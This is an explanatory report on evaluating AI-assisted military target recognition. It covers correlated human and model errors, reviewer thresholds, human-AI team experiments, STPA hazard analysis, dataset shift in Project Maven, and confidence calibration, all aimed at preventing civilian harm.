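Multiplying a model's error rate by a reviewer's gives the rate at which both will be wrong only if the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the model's. Under that assumption, if the model is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer working alone is wrong 10% of the time, both will be wrong 0.5% of the time.

A model and its human reviewer usually make some of the same errors, because some images are hard for both. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show vehicles half hidden by trees or smoke. The model gets 40 of these and 10 of the other 900 wrong, for a total of 50. The reviewer gets 50 of the hard images and 50 of the easy ones wrong, for a total of 100. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, both will be wrong on about 20 of the hard images and perhaps one easy one. Multiplying their overall error rates, 5% and 10%, would predict only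 5 shared errors instead of about 21.

There is good evidence of shared errors outside the military. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. They simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person chose the correct answer only 47% of the time, and so made the same mistake as the AI slightly more often than not.

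The procedure still did about 4.5 percentage points better overall than showing people the AI's advice, mainly because people who received correct advice often stuck to their own wrong answer. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse. Whether the overall gain is worth that loss depends on how much harm the AI's errors do, and in targeting they may do far more harm than the average error.

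People also gain less from an AI that makes the same errors they do. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues tested several tasks and found smaller gains on book reviews, where the AI's errors matched people's more closely than in the other tasks.

Multiplying the model's error rate by the reviewer's also fails because seeing the model's output changes how people look. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that computer marks on breast scans help viewers when they are correct and hurt their search when they are wrong. A reviewer's error rate without the model is therefore the wrong number to use. In Kunar's experiments, people missed fewer cancers if they searched the scan before seeing the marks, without raising more false alarms. A change in procedure can thus change the catch rate even when the model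 stays the same.

An operator's c and w can therefore change with the model, the workload and the time available. An evaluator who measured them with last year's model at a quiet desk cannot assume they will be the same with a new one in a busy headquarters.

### How an operator's threshold shifts

Signal detection theory helps explain these changes by distinguishing between how well someone can tell targets from non-targets and how much evidence they require before saying "target".

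Suppose every vehicle gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is military. For civilian vehicles, the amounts form a bell curve. For military vehicles, they form a second bell curve of the same width, centred further to the right. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′. The reviewer approves any vehicle whose evidence exceeds some threshold. Because the curves overlap, lowering the threshold approves more military vehicles and more civilian ones. If H is the share of military vehicles approved and F the share of civilian ones, then

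d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The position of the threshold, called the criterion, is −½[z(H) + z(F)]. It is zero for someone with no leaning either way and negative for someone who leans towards approval.

In the rare-target example, the careful reviewer has a d′ of 2.9 and a criterion of −0.2, while the hurried reviewer has a d′ of 2.3 and a criterion of −0.9. Hurry lowered the criterion and made the reviewer worse at telling the vehicles apart. If only the criterion had moved, a reviewer who approved 98% of the true marks would have approved about 95 civilian vehicles instead of 198. The rest of the increase comes from lost sensitivity. A commander could raise the criterion by ordering the reviewer to be stricter, but restoring sensitivity would require something like more time or a better image.

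A threshold that depends on the model's output is not a mistake in itself. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best strategy uses a lower threshold when the system raises an alert and a higher one when it does not. In the rare-target example, the odds against a marked vehicle being military are 5.5 to 1, while for an unmarked vehicle they are about 940 to 1. If both kinds of error cost the same, a reviewer should demand far stronger evidence before calling an unmarked vehicle military. (This assumes that the reviewer's evidence adds something to the model's, which is less true when both find the same images hard.)

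Operators can go wrong when they apply a threshold for approving marks that they brought from a different setting. In an exercise where half the vehicles were military, a mark would have been right 18 times for every time it was wrong, so an analyst could sensibly approve it on very little evidence. Approving marks on so little evidence would be disastrous in a setting where most of them are wrong.

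Experiments show that people adjust their thresholds to how common targets are. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier studies that making targets rarer can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30–40% or more. The main cause is a higher threshold for saying "target", and professionals such as radiologists show a similar pattern to novices. In a breast-screening study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians missed cancers when only one case in a hundred had cancer, but found the same cancers when half the cases did. An analyst who checks a very accurate model rarely sees a wrong mark, so a similar effect would reduce the share of wrong marks the analyst catches.

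But the direction of the shift is hard to predict. In several studies that Caruso and colleagues describe, people raised their thresholds for rare targets only when experimenters told them whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, people in some classification tasks became more willing to say "target" as targets became rarer. Analysts who rarely learn what a vehicle really was may therefore behave differently from people in experiments with immediate feedback.

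Accuracy can also stay level while the amount of evidence people require changes. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment with an automated target recognition aid, participants were 81% accurate when the aid raised few false alarms and 82% accurate when it raised many. But their bias towards one answer or the other differed between the two settings, and the size of the difference depended on whether the experimenters had told them about the aid's own bias. The aid did not clearly improve accuracy, since participants scored 84% in a later round without it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that measures of accuracy and of agreement with an AI can hide a change in the evidence people require. For a weapon crew, such a change could mean more dead civilians and fewer missed launchers at the same overall accuracy.

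### What experiments on human-AI teams find

The largest review of older experiments suggests that a person working with an AI often does no better than the better of the two alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

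The effect of combining people with AI depended largely on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. When the AI did, adding people reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In terms of the formula, operators in the latter experiments introduced more errors than they caught.

Models with the same accuracy can produce different results when people use them. In one experiment in the review, Cabrera and colleagues gave people an AI that was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and another that was 73% accurate at classifying birds, with the same interface and participant pool. People alone were 55% accurate on the hotel reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's help, they reached 69% on the hotel reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro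 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, later repeated the analysis with newer experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. People with an AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The same three researchers led both reviews, so this was not an independent replication. In the newer review, AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and describe those checks as small.

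These averages are weak evidence about any particular military system. The participants included students and online workers as well as doctors, and results varied widely between experiments. The newer review also left out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it is more relevant to software that summarises intelligence reports than to a vehicle detector. Most of the earlier experiments used a single measure of accuracy, although Vaccaro and colleagues point out that even where the AI is more accurate on average, people may be worth keeping in high-stakes work if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

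The results also don't justify removing the operator whenever the AI has the higher test score. That score was measured in the test conditions, and review can be a safeguard when conditions change. For the 95% model, whose operators catch 20% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs, review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.9% in the test conditions. If snow raises the model's error rate to 40%, the same review lowers the final rate to about 33%, which is still far too high to keep using the system.

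### What a model test does establish

There is a strong practical case for model tests. A computer can run thousands of images overnight and repeat the test exactly after every software update. Human trials are slow and expensive, and Helmer and colleagues note that most systems will have tens of participants at best. Shared test sets have also helped the field measure progress. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report advising the US Air Force, describes the annual ImageNet contest, in which researchers tested image classifiers on the same pictures. The winning error rate fell to 15.3% in 2012, and in 2015 another model reached 4.94% on the 2012 data, slightly below the human rate of 5.1%.

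A good model test establishes e for the conditions it covers. Testers can break the result down by weather, terrain and type of vehicle, and compare one version with another. They can also reject a plainly unfit model without using operators' time. If operators will look only at the model's marks, testers also learn the maximum number of targets the operators can find, which is 90 out of 100 in the rare-target example. All of this depends on the test data resembling the place where the model will be used, as the Air Force committee stressed.

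Testing a model alone does not measure how often people will correct its errors or override its correct outputs. Helmer and colleagues say that many military systems rely on a person to fix the machine's errors, but that evaluators generally do not test effectively whether people will do so, and often ignore the possibility that people will override correct outputs. The Air Force committee wanted to know whether a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, the AI alone or the previous version of the team. In 2023, it found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for measuring how well people and systems work together.

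The model's score still helps in planning that measurement because it determines how well operators must perform. If the model is 95% accurate, their catch rate must be more than 19 times their wrongful override rate for the review to remove more errors than it adds.

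## Defining the whole system and its hazards before testing

A catch rate of 70% means little unless the assessor knows which operators achieved it, what was on their screens, how much time they had and what decision they were making. Before measuring anything, the assessor therefore has to define the whole system: the model, its interface, its operators, their training and procedures, and the conditions of use.

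### What to write down first

The description should start with the decision that the system supports. "Finding military vehicles" is too vague, because a false mark does little harm if a patrol uses it to choose a road, but may kill someone if a commander uses it to choose a target. In the farmland case, the decision is whether to strike a vehicle that the software has labeled a launcher.

The description should then name the people who can approve a strike, refuse it or stop it after approval, and list what each person sees. The commander in the farmland case could approve a strike but saw only a symbol and the word "confirmed", while the analyst who saw the video could only confirm or reject marks. It is unclear whether anyone could have called off the strike in time if the analyst had spotted the sprinklers a minute after approval.

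The moment when people can no longer intervene is easy to overlook. In a case study from the TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), written for the European Defence Agency, a drone operator attacks armoured vehicles while the enemy may be jamming her radio link. Her drone can steer itself through the final approach once she switches on this mode and confirms the target. The video then cuts out several hundred metres before the drone reaches the target. From that point she cannot abort the attack, and she does not know whether the drone is still heading for the vehicle she chose. "A human confirms every target" would be a true description of this system but would omit that nobody can withdraw the confirmation once the link fails.

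The drone's software also cannot tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones, because both sides use similar equipment. The operator therefore keeps the autonomous mode off while she flies over her own troops, and this precaution is as much a part of the system as the software.

The conditions of use include terrain, season, weather, sensors, jamming and the number of marks an analyst must review in an hour. Checking whether the model's training data match those conditions is a separate step. Success and harm need separate entries.

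The assessor chooses where to draw the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, advise including the parts that the designers have some control over. Engineers at a nuclear plant, for example, can control a release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it. A defence ministry should draw a wider boundary than a software company because it also controls staffing, deadlines and target records.

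The people who supervise the work also belong inside the system boundary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates a task layer, where an AI does the work or helps people do it, from an oversight layer, where others monitor that work and may step in. Each layer combines people, technology and organisation. A duty officer who oversees five strike cells also relies on a screen and has a workload to manage, and can miss things for the same reasons as an analyst.

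### Who acts and who can intervene

The phrase "human in the loop" gives very little of this detail. *Principles into Practice* points out that "the loop" can mean anything from a strategic decision to a real-time task, and that many people who use the phrase never specify which they mean. In *Preposition Salad*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) offer a framework to clarify the terms. Its main question, as they describe it in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025), is whose action the task strictly requires: the person's, the AI's or both. They then ask whether the other party can control the system directly or only influence it, for example through warnings or settings. The table applies their main arrangements to the vehicle-detection system.

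| Arrangement | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human approver | The AI proposes one plan and waits for a person to approve it | The commander approves or refuses a proposed strike |
| Human selector | The AI offers several plans and a person picks one | The commander chooses among three marked vehicles |
| Human-AI team | Each does part of the task | The software searches open roads and the analyst searches farms |
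| Command by veto | The AI's plan goes ahead unless a person blocks it | A strike proceeds after 60 seconds unless the commander objects |
| Human supervisor | A person can step in while the AI operates | The software steers the drone and the analyst can take over |
| Executive command | A person guides how the AI operates without deciding each case | The commander tells the software to be more cautious |
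| Human-along-the-loop | The AI hands some cases to a person | The software passes doubtful marks to the analyst |
| AI-along-the-loop | A person hands some cases to the AI | The analyst asks the software to search one valley |
| AI-on-the-loop | A person acts and the AI can override | The software blocks a strike near a listed school |
| AI-over-the-loop | A person acts and the AI can only warn or inform | The software warns that an image is old |

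The choice between requiring an operator's approval and giving the operator a veto matters most when the operator does nothing. In that case, the system holds fire if it needs approval but strikes if the operator has only a veto. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes differed in this way. An overloaded commander is therefore mainly a danger to friendly troops when approval is required, and to civilians when there is only a veto. A policy that a person must have authority over every use of deadly force could allow either arrangement.

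One system can also contain several human-machine arrangements. In the farmland system, a human approver reviews only the vehicles that the software marks, and the software in effect acts alone on the rest. An assessor who writes "human approver" for the whole system would miss this.

Singh and Szajnfarber's terms are not standard. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the existing vocabulary "vexingly ambiguous" and propose a different taxonomy. For an assessment, the labels matter less than stating plainly who must act, who may act and what happens if nobody does.

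### The minefield simulation

Singh and Szajnfarber built a computer simulation to measure how much the arrangement affects the result. In the simulation, an uncrewed ground vehicle has to cross a network of roads, some of them mined. A drone scans the road ahead, a person or an AI classifies the footage as clear or not clear, and a person or an AI chooses the road. This repeats until the vehicle arrives. If the vehicle meets a mine, it has to stop to remove the mine, which takes time. The simulated AI works faster than the simulated human, but its accuracy varies more between terrains.

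The two researchers reported an early, simple version in *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*. The AI needed one minute to analyse a road, and the human expert needed 30 minutes. With the AI alone, the vehicle took about 76 minutes on average and hit at least one mine in a fifth of the runs. With the AI and a human approver who could send doubtful cases to the expert, it took about 102 minutes and hit none. With humans alone, it also hit none but took even longer.

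The later version covered many more arrangements and varied the map size, terrain and mine density. With technical performance held constant, changing how the human and the AI worked together significantly changed the results. Some arrangements produced results outside the range between the human-only and AI-only cases. An assessor therefore cannot test the people and the AI separately and assume that the combination will perform somewhere in between.

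The early version's timings suggest one way this could happen. If the AI takes one minute to analyse a road, the approver takes five to consider the result and the expert then takes 30, the total is 36 minutes, compared with 30 for the expert alone. A cautious approver who sent every road to the expert would make the combination slower than either the AI or the expert alone.

Enlarging the map while keeping the mine density and confidence levels the same also greatly changed how some arrangements compared. An arrangement that does well in a small training area may therefore do worse than others in a large one.

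No people took part in these simulated crossings, and the researchers wrote rules to represent human behaviour. In one arrangement, the simulated approver requires less confidence from the AI after each correct decision and 20% more after the vehicle meets a mine. In another, a "paranoia" value rises with each consecutive road classified as clear. Real people may do the opposite, because in some of the experiments on rare targets, people became less willing to report a target as targets became rarer.

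Better data on detection would not settle this. The simulation grew out of a US Army-sponsored student challenge. SERC's *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Armaments Systems Engineering* (2024) describes the challenge, whose organisers measured how well an AI and human experts found mines at four test events. Even if Singh and Szajnfarber used those measurements, the rules for trust and delegation would still be their own assumptions.

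The fullest account of the simulation is Singh's thesis, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, which is under embargo, so outsiders cannot yet examine the model in detail. According to its abstract, some arrangements were sensitive to changes in trust, and such simulations are a way to choose which arrangements to test with people. That is a sensible use. The simulation gives good reason to test the arrangement, but it cannot show, for example, that a veto is safer than an approval in a real strike cell.

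### Finding hazards with STPA

Once the system is on paper, the next task is to work out how it could cause harm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for this, based on the idea that an accident can happen even when no component fails. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, sensors on them produced false signals, which the software treated as a landing, and it shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected the false signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes a chain in which false feedback led to a wrong belief, then to an unsafe command and finally to a crash. A commander can likewise form a wrong belief from false feedback and give an unsafe command.

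STPA has four steps. Analysts begin by listing losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system cannot accept. In the farmland case, the list might be:

- L-1: death or injury of civilians
- L-2: death or injury of friendly troops

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Two would be:

- H-1: a strike approval is in force against something that is not a military target (L-1, L-2)
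- H-2: the system gives no warning of an enemy launcher within range of friendly troops (L-2)

H-1 is a hazard even if the truck turns out to be empty and nobody dies. The farmer's decision to drive through the valley is not a hazard, because the people who run the system cannot control it. "The analyst is distracted" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not go on the list either. Leveson and Thomas suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "strike approvals must be in force only against military targets".

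The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. In the farmland case, the commander can approve or cancel a strike, and the strike crew carries it out. The analyst and the software send information up to the commander, who forms a belief about the vehicle and acts on it. The diagram shows which commands people can send, without assuming that anyone will obey them. The diagram alone can expose flaws, and in this case it shows that the analyst has the video but must rely on the commander, who doesn't have it, to cancel a strike.

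In the third step, analysts take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways, which for "approve strike" might look like this:

- **Not given:** the commander does not approve a strike on a launcher that is about to fire on friendly troops.
- **Given:** the commander approves a strike when the marked vehicle is a farm truck.
- **Given at the wrong time:** the commander approves a strike after the launcher has left and a farm truck has parked in its place.
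- **Lasting too long or too short a time:** the commander leaves a standing approval in force after the launcher has left.

The first entry may need its own hazard, because H-2 covers missing warnings but not warnings that nobody acts on. Revising the hazard list in this way is a normal part of STPA. Each entry must also state the real situation, such as "when the marked vehicle is a farm truck". The commander's mistaken belief that it is a launcher is a cause, which belongs in the fourth step.

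The fourth step of STPA produces causal scenarios. Analysts ask why someone might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect. For example, the commander might cancel a strike but the message might not reach the crew. Beginners can get stuck at this step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure that also helps reviewers find gaps.

Suppose that at 09:40 the drone photographs a real launcher parked under some trees. The model labels it correctly, and the analyst confirms the mark at 10:10. But at 10:05 a patrol had reported that the launcher had driven off, and a farm truck has since parked in the same place. At 10:20 the commander approves a strike. The finished entry could look like this:

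| Part of the analysis | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | Death or injury of civilians (L-1) |
| Hazard | A strike approval is in force against something that is not a military target (H-1) |
| Unsafe control action | The commander approves a strike when the image behind it is older than the target's last known change |
| Causal scenario | The patrol's report goes into a log that the strike software does not read. The commander's screen shows when the analyst confirmed the mark, but not when the drone took the image. The commander believes the launcher is still there. |
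| Safety constraint | The commander must not approve a strike on an image older than the target's last known change |
| Design change | Connect the patrol log to the strike software, show the time of each image, and block approval until the analyst has checked a newer one |
| What to test | Whether commanders notice an old image when the patrol's report fails to reach the software |

The model labeled the launcher correctly, and the analyst was right about what the image showed. This case would have counted as a success in a test of the model's accuracy.

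### Checking each handover early in design

STPA starts from dangerous commands, but an analyst can also start from the points where information passes between a person and a machine. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose doing this early in design, when changes are cheaper. All three work at Synoptix, an engineering firm.

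The method has five steps. Analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side, mark each point where the two interact, apply a general list of possible failures, adapt that list to the system, and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. They ask whether the machine's output changes a lot after a small change in the input, whether it reports how uncertain it is, and whether its performance declines gradually at the edge of its operating envelope. They also ask whether the person might use the output as the designer intended, use it in other ways, or ignore it.

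Larwood and colleagues' worked example is an imaginary AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. They based it on a 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed an earlier chance to land an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. One possible failure is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. If this keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore the AI or accept its recommendations without understanding them. An assessor would need to look for both errors, because the same display fault could cause either.

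In the farmland case, designers who ask the question about small changes might find that the label switches between "launcher" and "truck" as the drone circles. They could then decide whether to show the analyst these switches, which are a useful sign that the classification is uncertain, or only the most recent label.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate their method but do not test whether it finds more problems than other methods. They also say it should not replace established work on safety and human factors. Its main advantage is that a design team can use it before there is any software to test.

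### Fault trees and human reliability analysis

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as "strike on a civilian vehicle", and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If analysts know the probability of each failure, they can calculate the probability of the event and see which failures contribute most. This works well for hardware with a long service record, and would be a reasonable way to estimate how often a drone's radio will fail.

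Leveson and Thomas object that the calculation treats failures as random and largely independent, which they consider wrong for software and people. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. In a strike cell, multiplying the model's error rate by the analyst's would also understate how often both make the same error. A fault tree can include the stale image if somebody thinks of it, but someone who looks only for broken parts will find nothing wrong.

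According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, in every comparison made, and at a lower cost. They teach the method and have an interest in its success, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for some of the comparisons instead of describing them. It is easier to accept that STPA finds different problems than that it always finds more, because analysts using STPA examine commands and beliefs that a list of component failures can easily omit.

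STPA's main weakness for an assessor is that it considers the worst case and does not estimate how likely a scenario is. Analysts can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, but if 40 of them end in civilian deaths, the method alone cannot show which five to include in an expensive trial.

Human reliability analysis can help with this choice. Engineers developed much of it for nuclear power plants. Practitioners break a job into steps, estimate how often people get each step wrong, and adjust the estimates for conditions such as stress, poor displays or lack of time. They might predict, for example, that a three-minute check will often fail when the operator has 20 seconds. But an error rate from a control room may not apply to an analyst reviewing AI marks, because the share of errors the analyst catches can change with the model. These estimates are therefore more useful for deciding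 what to measure than for replacing measurement.

For a decision-support system, it makes sense to begin with STPA, because an assessor cannot estimate the probability of a scenario that nobody has thought of. Fault trees can then cover the hardware, and rough estimates of human error can help assessors choose the scenarios for a trial.

### Two common mistakes

Many assessments treat the software as the whole system. Their hazard lists cover only misclassification, low confidence and crashes, and don't mention the commander. Such an assessment would have left out the patrol's log in the stale-image case and the target record before the Minab strike.

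Another mistake is to list "human review" as a safeguard without stating what the reviewer must notice. STPA guards against this by requiring analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls for four properties beyond having a human in the loop. People must be able to reject an output without disrupting the work, and to see which model, data and rules produced it. The system must automatically escalate doubtful or grave cases, and no output may trigger force by itself.

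These properties make a good review possible but do not guarantee one. An analyst with all four could still confirm the farm truck as a launcher if nobody had said to look for sprinklers. A usable entry would read, "Before confirming a launcher, the analyst compares the time of the image with the latest patrol report, looks for farm equipment on the vehicle, and can hold the strike until a newer image arrives." An evaluator can then show an analyst an old image, or an image of a truck full of pipes, and count how often the check works.

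## Checking training-data assumptions and model behaviour against the place of use

An assessor who knows where, when and with which sensors people will use a system can compare those conditions with the data the model learned from. Suppose the supplier of the farmland detector describes its training data as 40,000 frames of drone video from dry, open country. A colour camera shot the video at an angle on summer days, and contractors drew boxes around launchers, trucks and tanks. Each detail implies a training-data assumption, and the assessor can test most of these assumptions without involving operators.

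| Dataset description | Assumption | Test in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, open country | Vehicles stand out from the ground as they did there | Compare results on roads, in crops and under trees |
| Summer | Snow, mud and bare trees make little difference | Film the same vehicles in every season of use |
| Colour camera | The valley's drones carry a similar camera | Film the same vehicles with both cameras |
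| Slanting view | Drones will not look straight down | Film parked vehicles from several angles |
| Launchers, trucks and tanks | A truck carrying long tubes is a launcher | Include irrigation trucks, timber lorries and wrecks |
| Contractors drew the boxes | The contractors could recognise a launcher | Ask two specialists to relabel a sample independently |
| No mention of decoys | The enemy will not hide or imitate launchers | Ask a team to camouflage launchers and build decoys |

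### Getting a fair test from local images

The test needs held-out data, meaning images that the developers did not use to train or adjust the model. Holding out a random tenth of the original 40,000 frames would not measure how well the model works in the valley, because those frames also show dry, open country.

Video can also make a test too easy. At 30 frames a second, a ten-second pass over one truck yields 300 almost identical images. If some go into the training set and others into the test set, the model gets credit for recognising a truck it saw in training. Testers should therefore put all footage from a flight into the same set, count vehicles instead of frames, and include enough vehicles to estimate accuracy precisely. If the model labels 18 of 20 vehicles correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 70% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval). With 180 out of 200, the range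 narrows to 85% to 93%.

Some assumptions can fail even when new images look just like those used in training. Snow changes how the images look, and software can detect this by comparing new images with old ones, even if nobody knows what the vehicles are. But at planting time, the relation between image and vehicle type changes, because an image that would have shown a launcher in the desert shows a farmer's truck in the valley. Comparing images cannot reveal this, so someone has to find out what the trucks are, perhaps by sending a patrol.

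Changing one condition at a time also helps identify why a program fails. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. When it then received data from a different sensor viewing several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed, so the test does not show which change caused the poor result. If it was the angle, crews could fly a different path, but a problem with the sensor might require new training images. Testing both sensors at both angles, with the same number of missiles each time, would show how much the sensor and the angle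 each affect accuracy, and whether changing both makes the problem worse.

Images of enemy equipment are scarce. As the same article notes, it is easier to photograph pedestrians from every angle than Russian or Chinese missiles, so developers increasingly train models on synthetic images, which software generates from real ones. If testers use the same software to make the test images, a model may score well only because it has learned how the software depicts missiles. Testing the model on even a small set of real photographs kept out of training would be a useful check.

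### Maven in the desert, the Philippines and Ukraine

Project Maven, the Pentagon effort that produced the Maven Smart System, shows how badly a detector can perform in a new place. Much of the public detail comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who published a history of the project in 2026.

Project Maven began in 2017, and by the end of that year its team had sent software to Somalia to detect objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. The models later became more helpful. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, but more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong. A tool with that record can help an analyst who treats each mark as a reason to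 look again, but it would be dangerous if the marks went straight to a commander.

Label quality was an early problem. Manson told The Wire China that volunteers from the armed services had labeled images inconsistently, and that some had scrawled expletives on them. The team then tried commercial companies, with mixed success. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract out for labeling alone.

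Once the algorithms worked well enough in the desert, the team tried them in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. Accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing strike damage.

*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how American staff gathered more satellite images and pressed companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, using pictures of the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Detection scores that had fallen to between 10% and 30% began to recover after retraining, though Manson told The Wire China that this took time. Kraus writes that by May 2022 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine,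 with 267 on its busiest day. But a line of tanks on a road is easy to detect, so an assessor would want separate results for single tanks in woodland before concluding that the problem was solved.

Maven's percentages are hard to use in an assessment. "30% accuracy" could mean that the software found 30% of the vehicles or that 30% of its marks were right. The team also had no baseline for human performance. If analysts had found most of the tanks in the same snowy images, the training data would have been the likely problem, but if they had also missed most of them, the images may have been too poor. Maven's staff argued that such comparisons were unfair because software can search far more territory than people. A good baseline can allow for this by giving people and software the same area and an hour to search it.

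Similar problems occur at sea. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But on a drone boat with one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can disrupt tracking. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's technology as distinguishing objects "with high accuracy". To use that claim, an assessor would need to know which terrain, season, sensor and targets it was based on.

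### Checking the confidence scores

The Air Force program's accuracy was 25% but its confidence was about 90%, and the confidence worried Simpson more. He called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

A model's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that nine in ten marks with a score of 0.9 are correct. To check this, testers group the marks by score and count the correct ones in each group. The farmland detector might produce these results, with 100 marks in each group:

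| Average score | Correct in dry, open country | Correct in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 64% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 45% |
| 0.85 | 84% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 55% |

An analyst could treat these scores as probabilities in dry country, but in the valley they are too high by 25 to 40 percentage points, with an average gap of 32.5. Statisticians call the average gap, weighted by the number of marks in each group, the expected calibration error. The Air Force program's overall confidence was about 65 points too high.

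Developers can adjust the scores to fit local results, so that a mark that used to show 0.95 shows 0.55. The analyst can then judge the risk more accurately, but the model is no better at telling launchers from farm trucks. At the display threshold of 0.8, no marks would appear, which is a good reason not to use this model in the valley yet. A model can also be perfectly calibrated without being useful. If it gives every mark a score of 0.5 and is right half the time, its scores don't help an analyst decide which marks to trust.

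Scores can also mislead when the only change is in how common the targets are. Suppose testers calibrated the detector on a set in which half the vehicles were military. A score of 0.91 then means odds of about 10 to 1 that a vehicle is military. But if only one vehicle in 100 in the valley is military, the odds before anyone looks at an image are 1 to 99, compared with 1 to 1 in the test set. As long as each type of vehicle looks the same in both places, the correction is:

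local odds = test odds × (local starting odds ÷ test starting odds)

This gives odds of 10.1 × (1/99), or about 0.10. The farm truck's score of 0.91 could then mean about a 9% chance that it was military, even if nothing else about the valley had changed. If one vehicle in 20 were military, the chance would be about 35%. The assessor therefore needs at least a rough local estimate of how common targets are.

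### When the model cannot answer "none of these"

An analyst may assume that software will say "I don't know" when it meets something unfamiliar. Many models have no such answer and can only give the best match from a fixed list. They often calculate the scores with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the model's raw value for label i, and pᵢ is that label's score. All the scores add up to 1. Suppose the raw values for the farm truck are 4 for "launcher", 1 for "truck" and 1 for "tank". The score for "launcher" is then 54.6 ÷ 60.0, or 0.91.

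Suppose another object fits all three labels poorly, with raw values of 1, −2 and −2. "Launcher" again scores 0.91, because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw values. The score shows that "launcher" fits much better than the other two labels, although the object may not fit any of them. An analyst who thinks the model could have answered "I don't know" will mistakenly take the label as evidence that the object is familiar.

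Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would not remove this mark. Adding an "irrigation truck" label might help if developers train the model on local images of these trucks. If the new label's raw value for the farm truck were 5, its score would be 0.71 and the score for "launcher" would fall to 0.26. A general "unknown" label is harder to train, because nobody can collect examples of everything that might appear in the images. Some detectors can leave an unfamiliar object unmarked, but then the output looks the same to the analyst as it would for an empty field.

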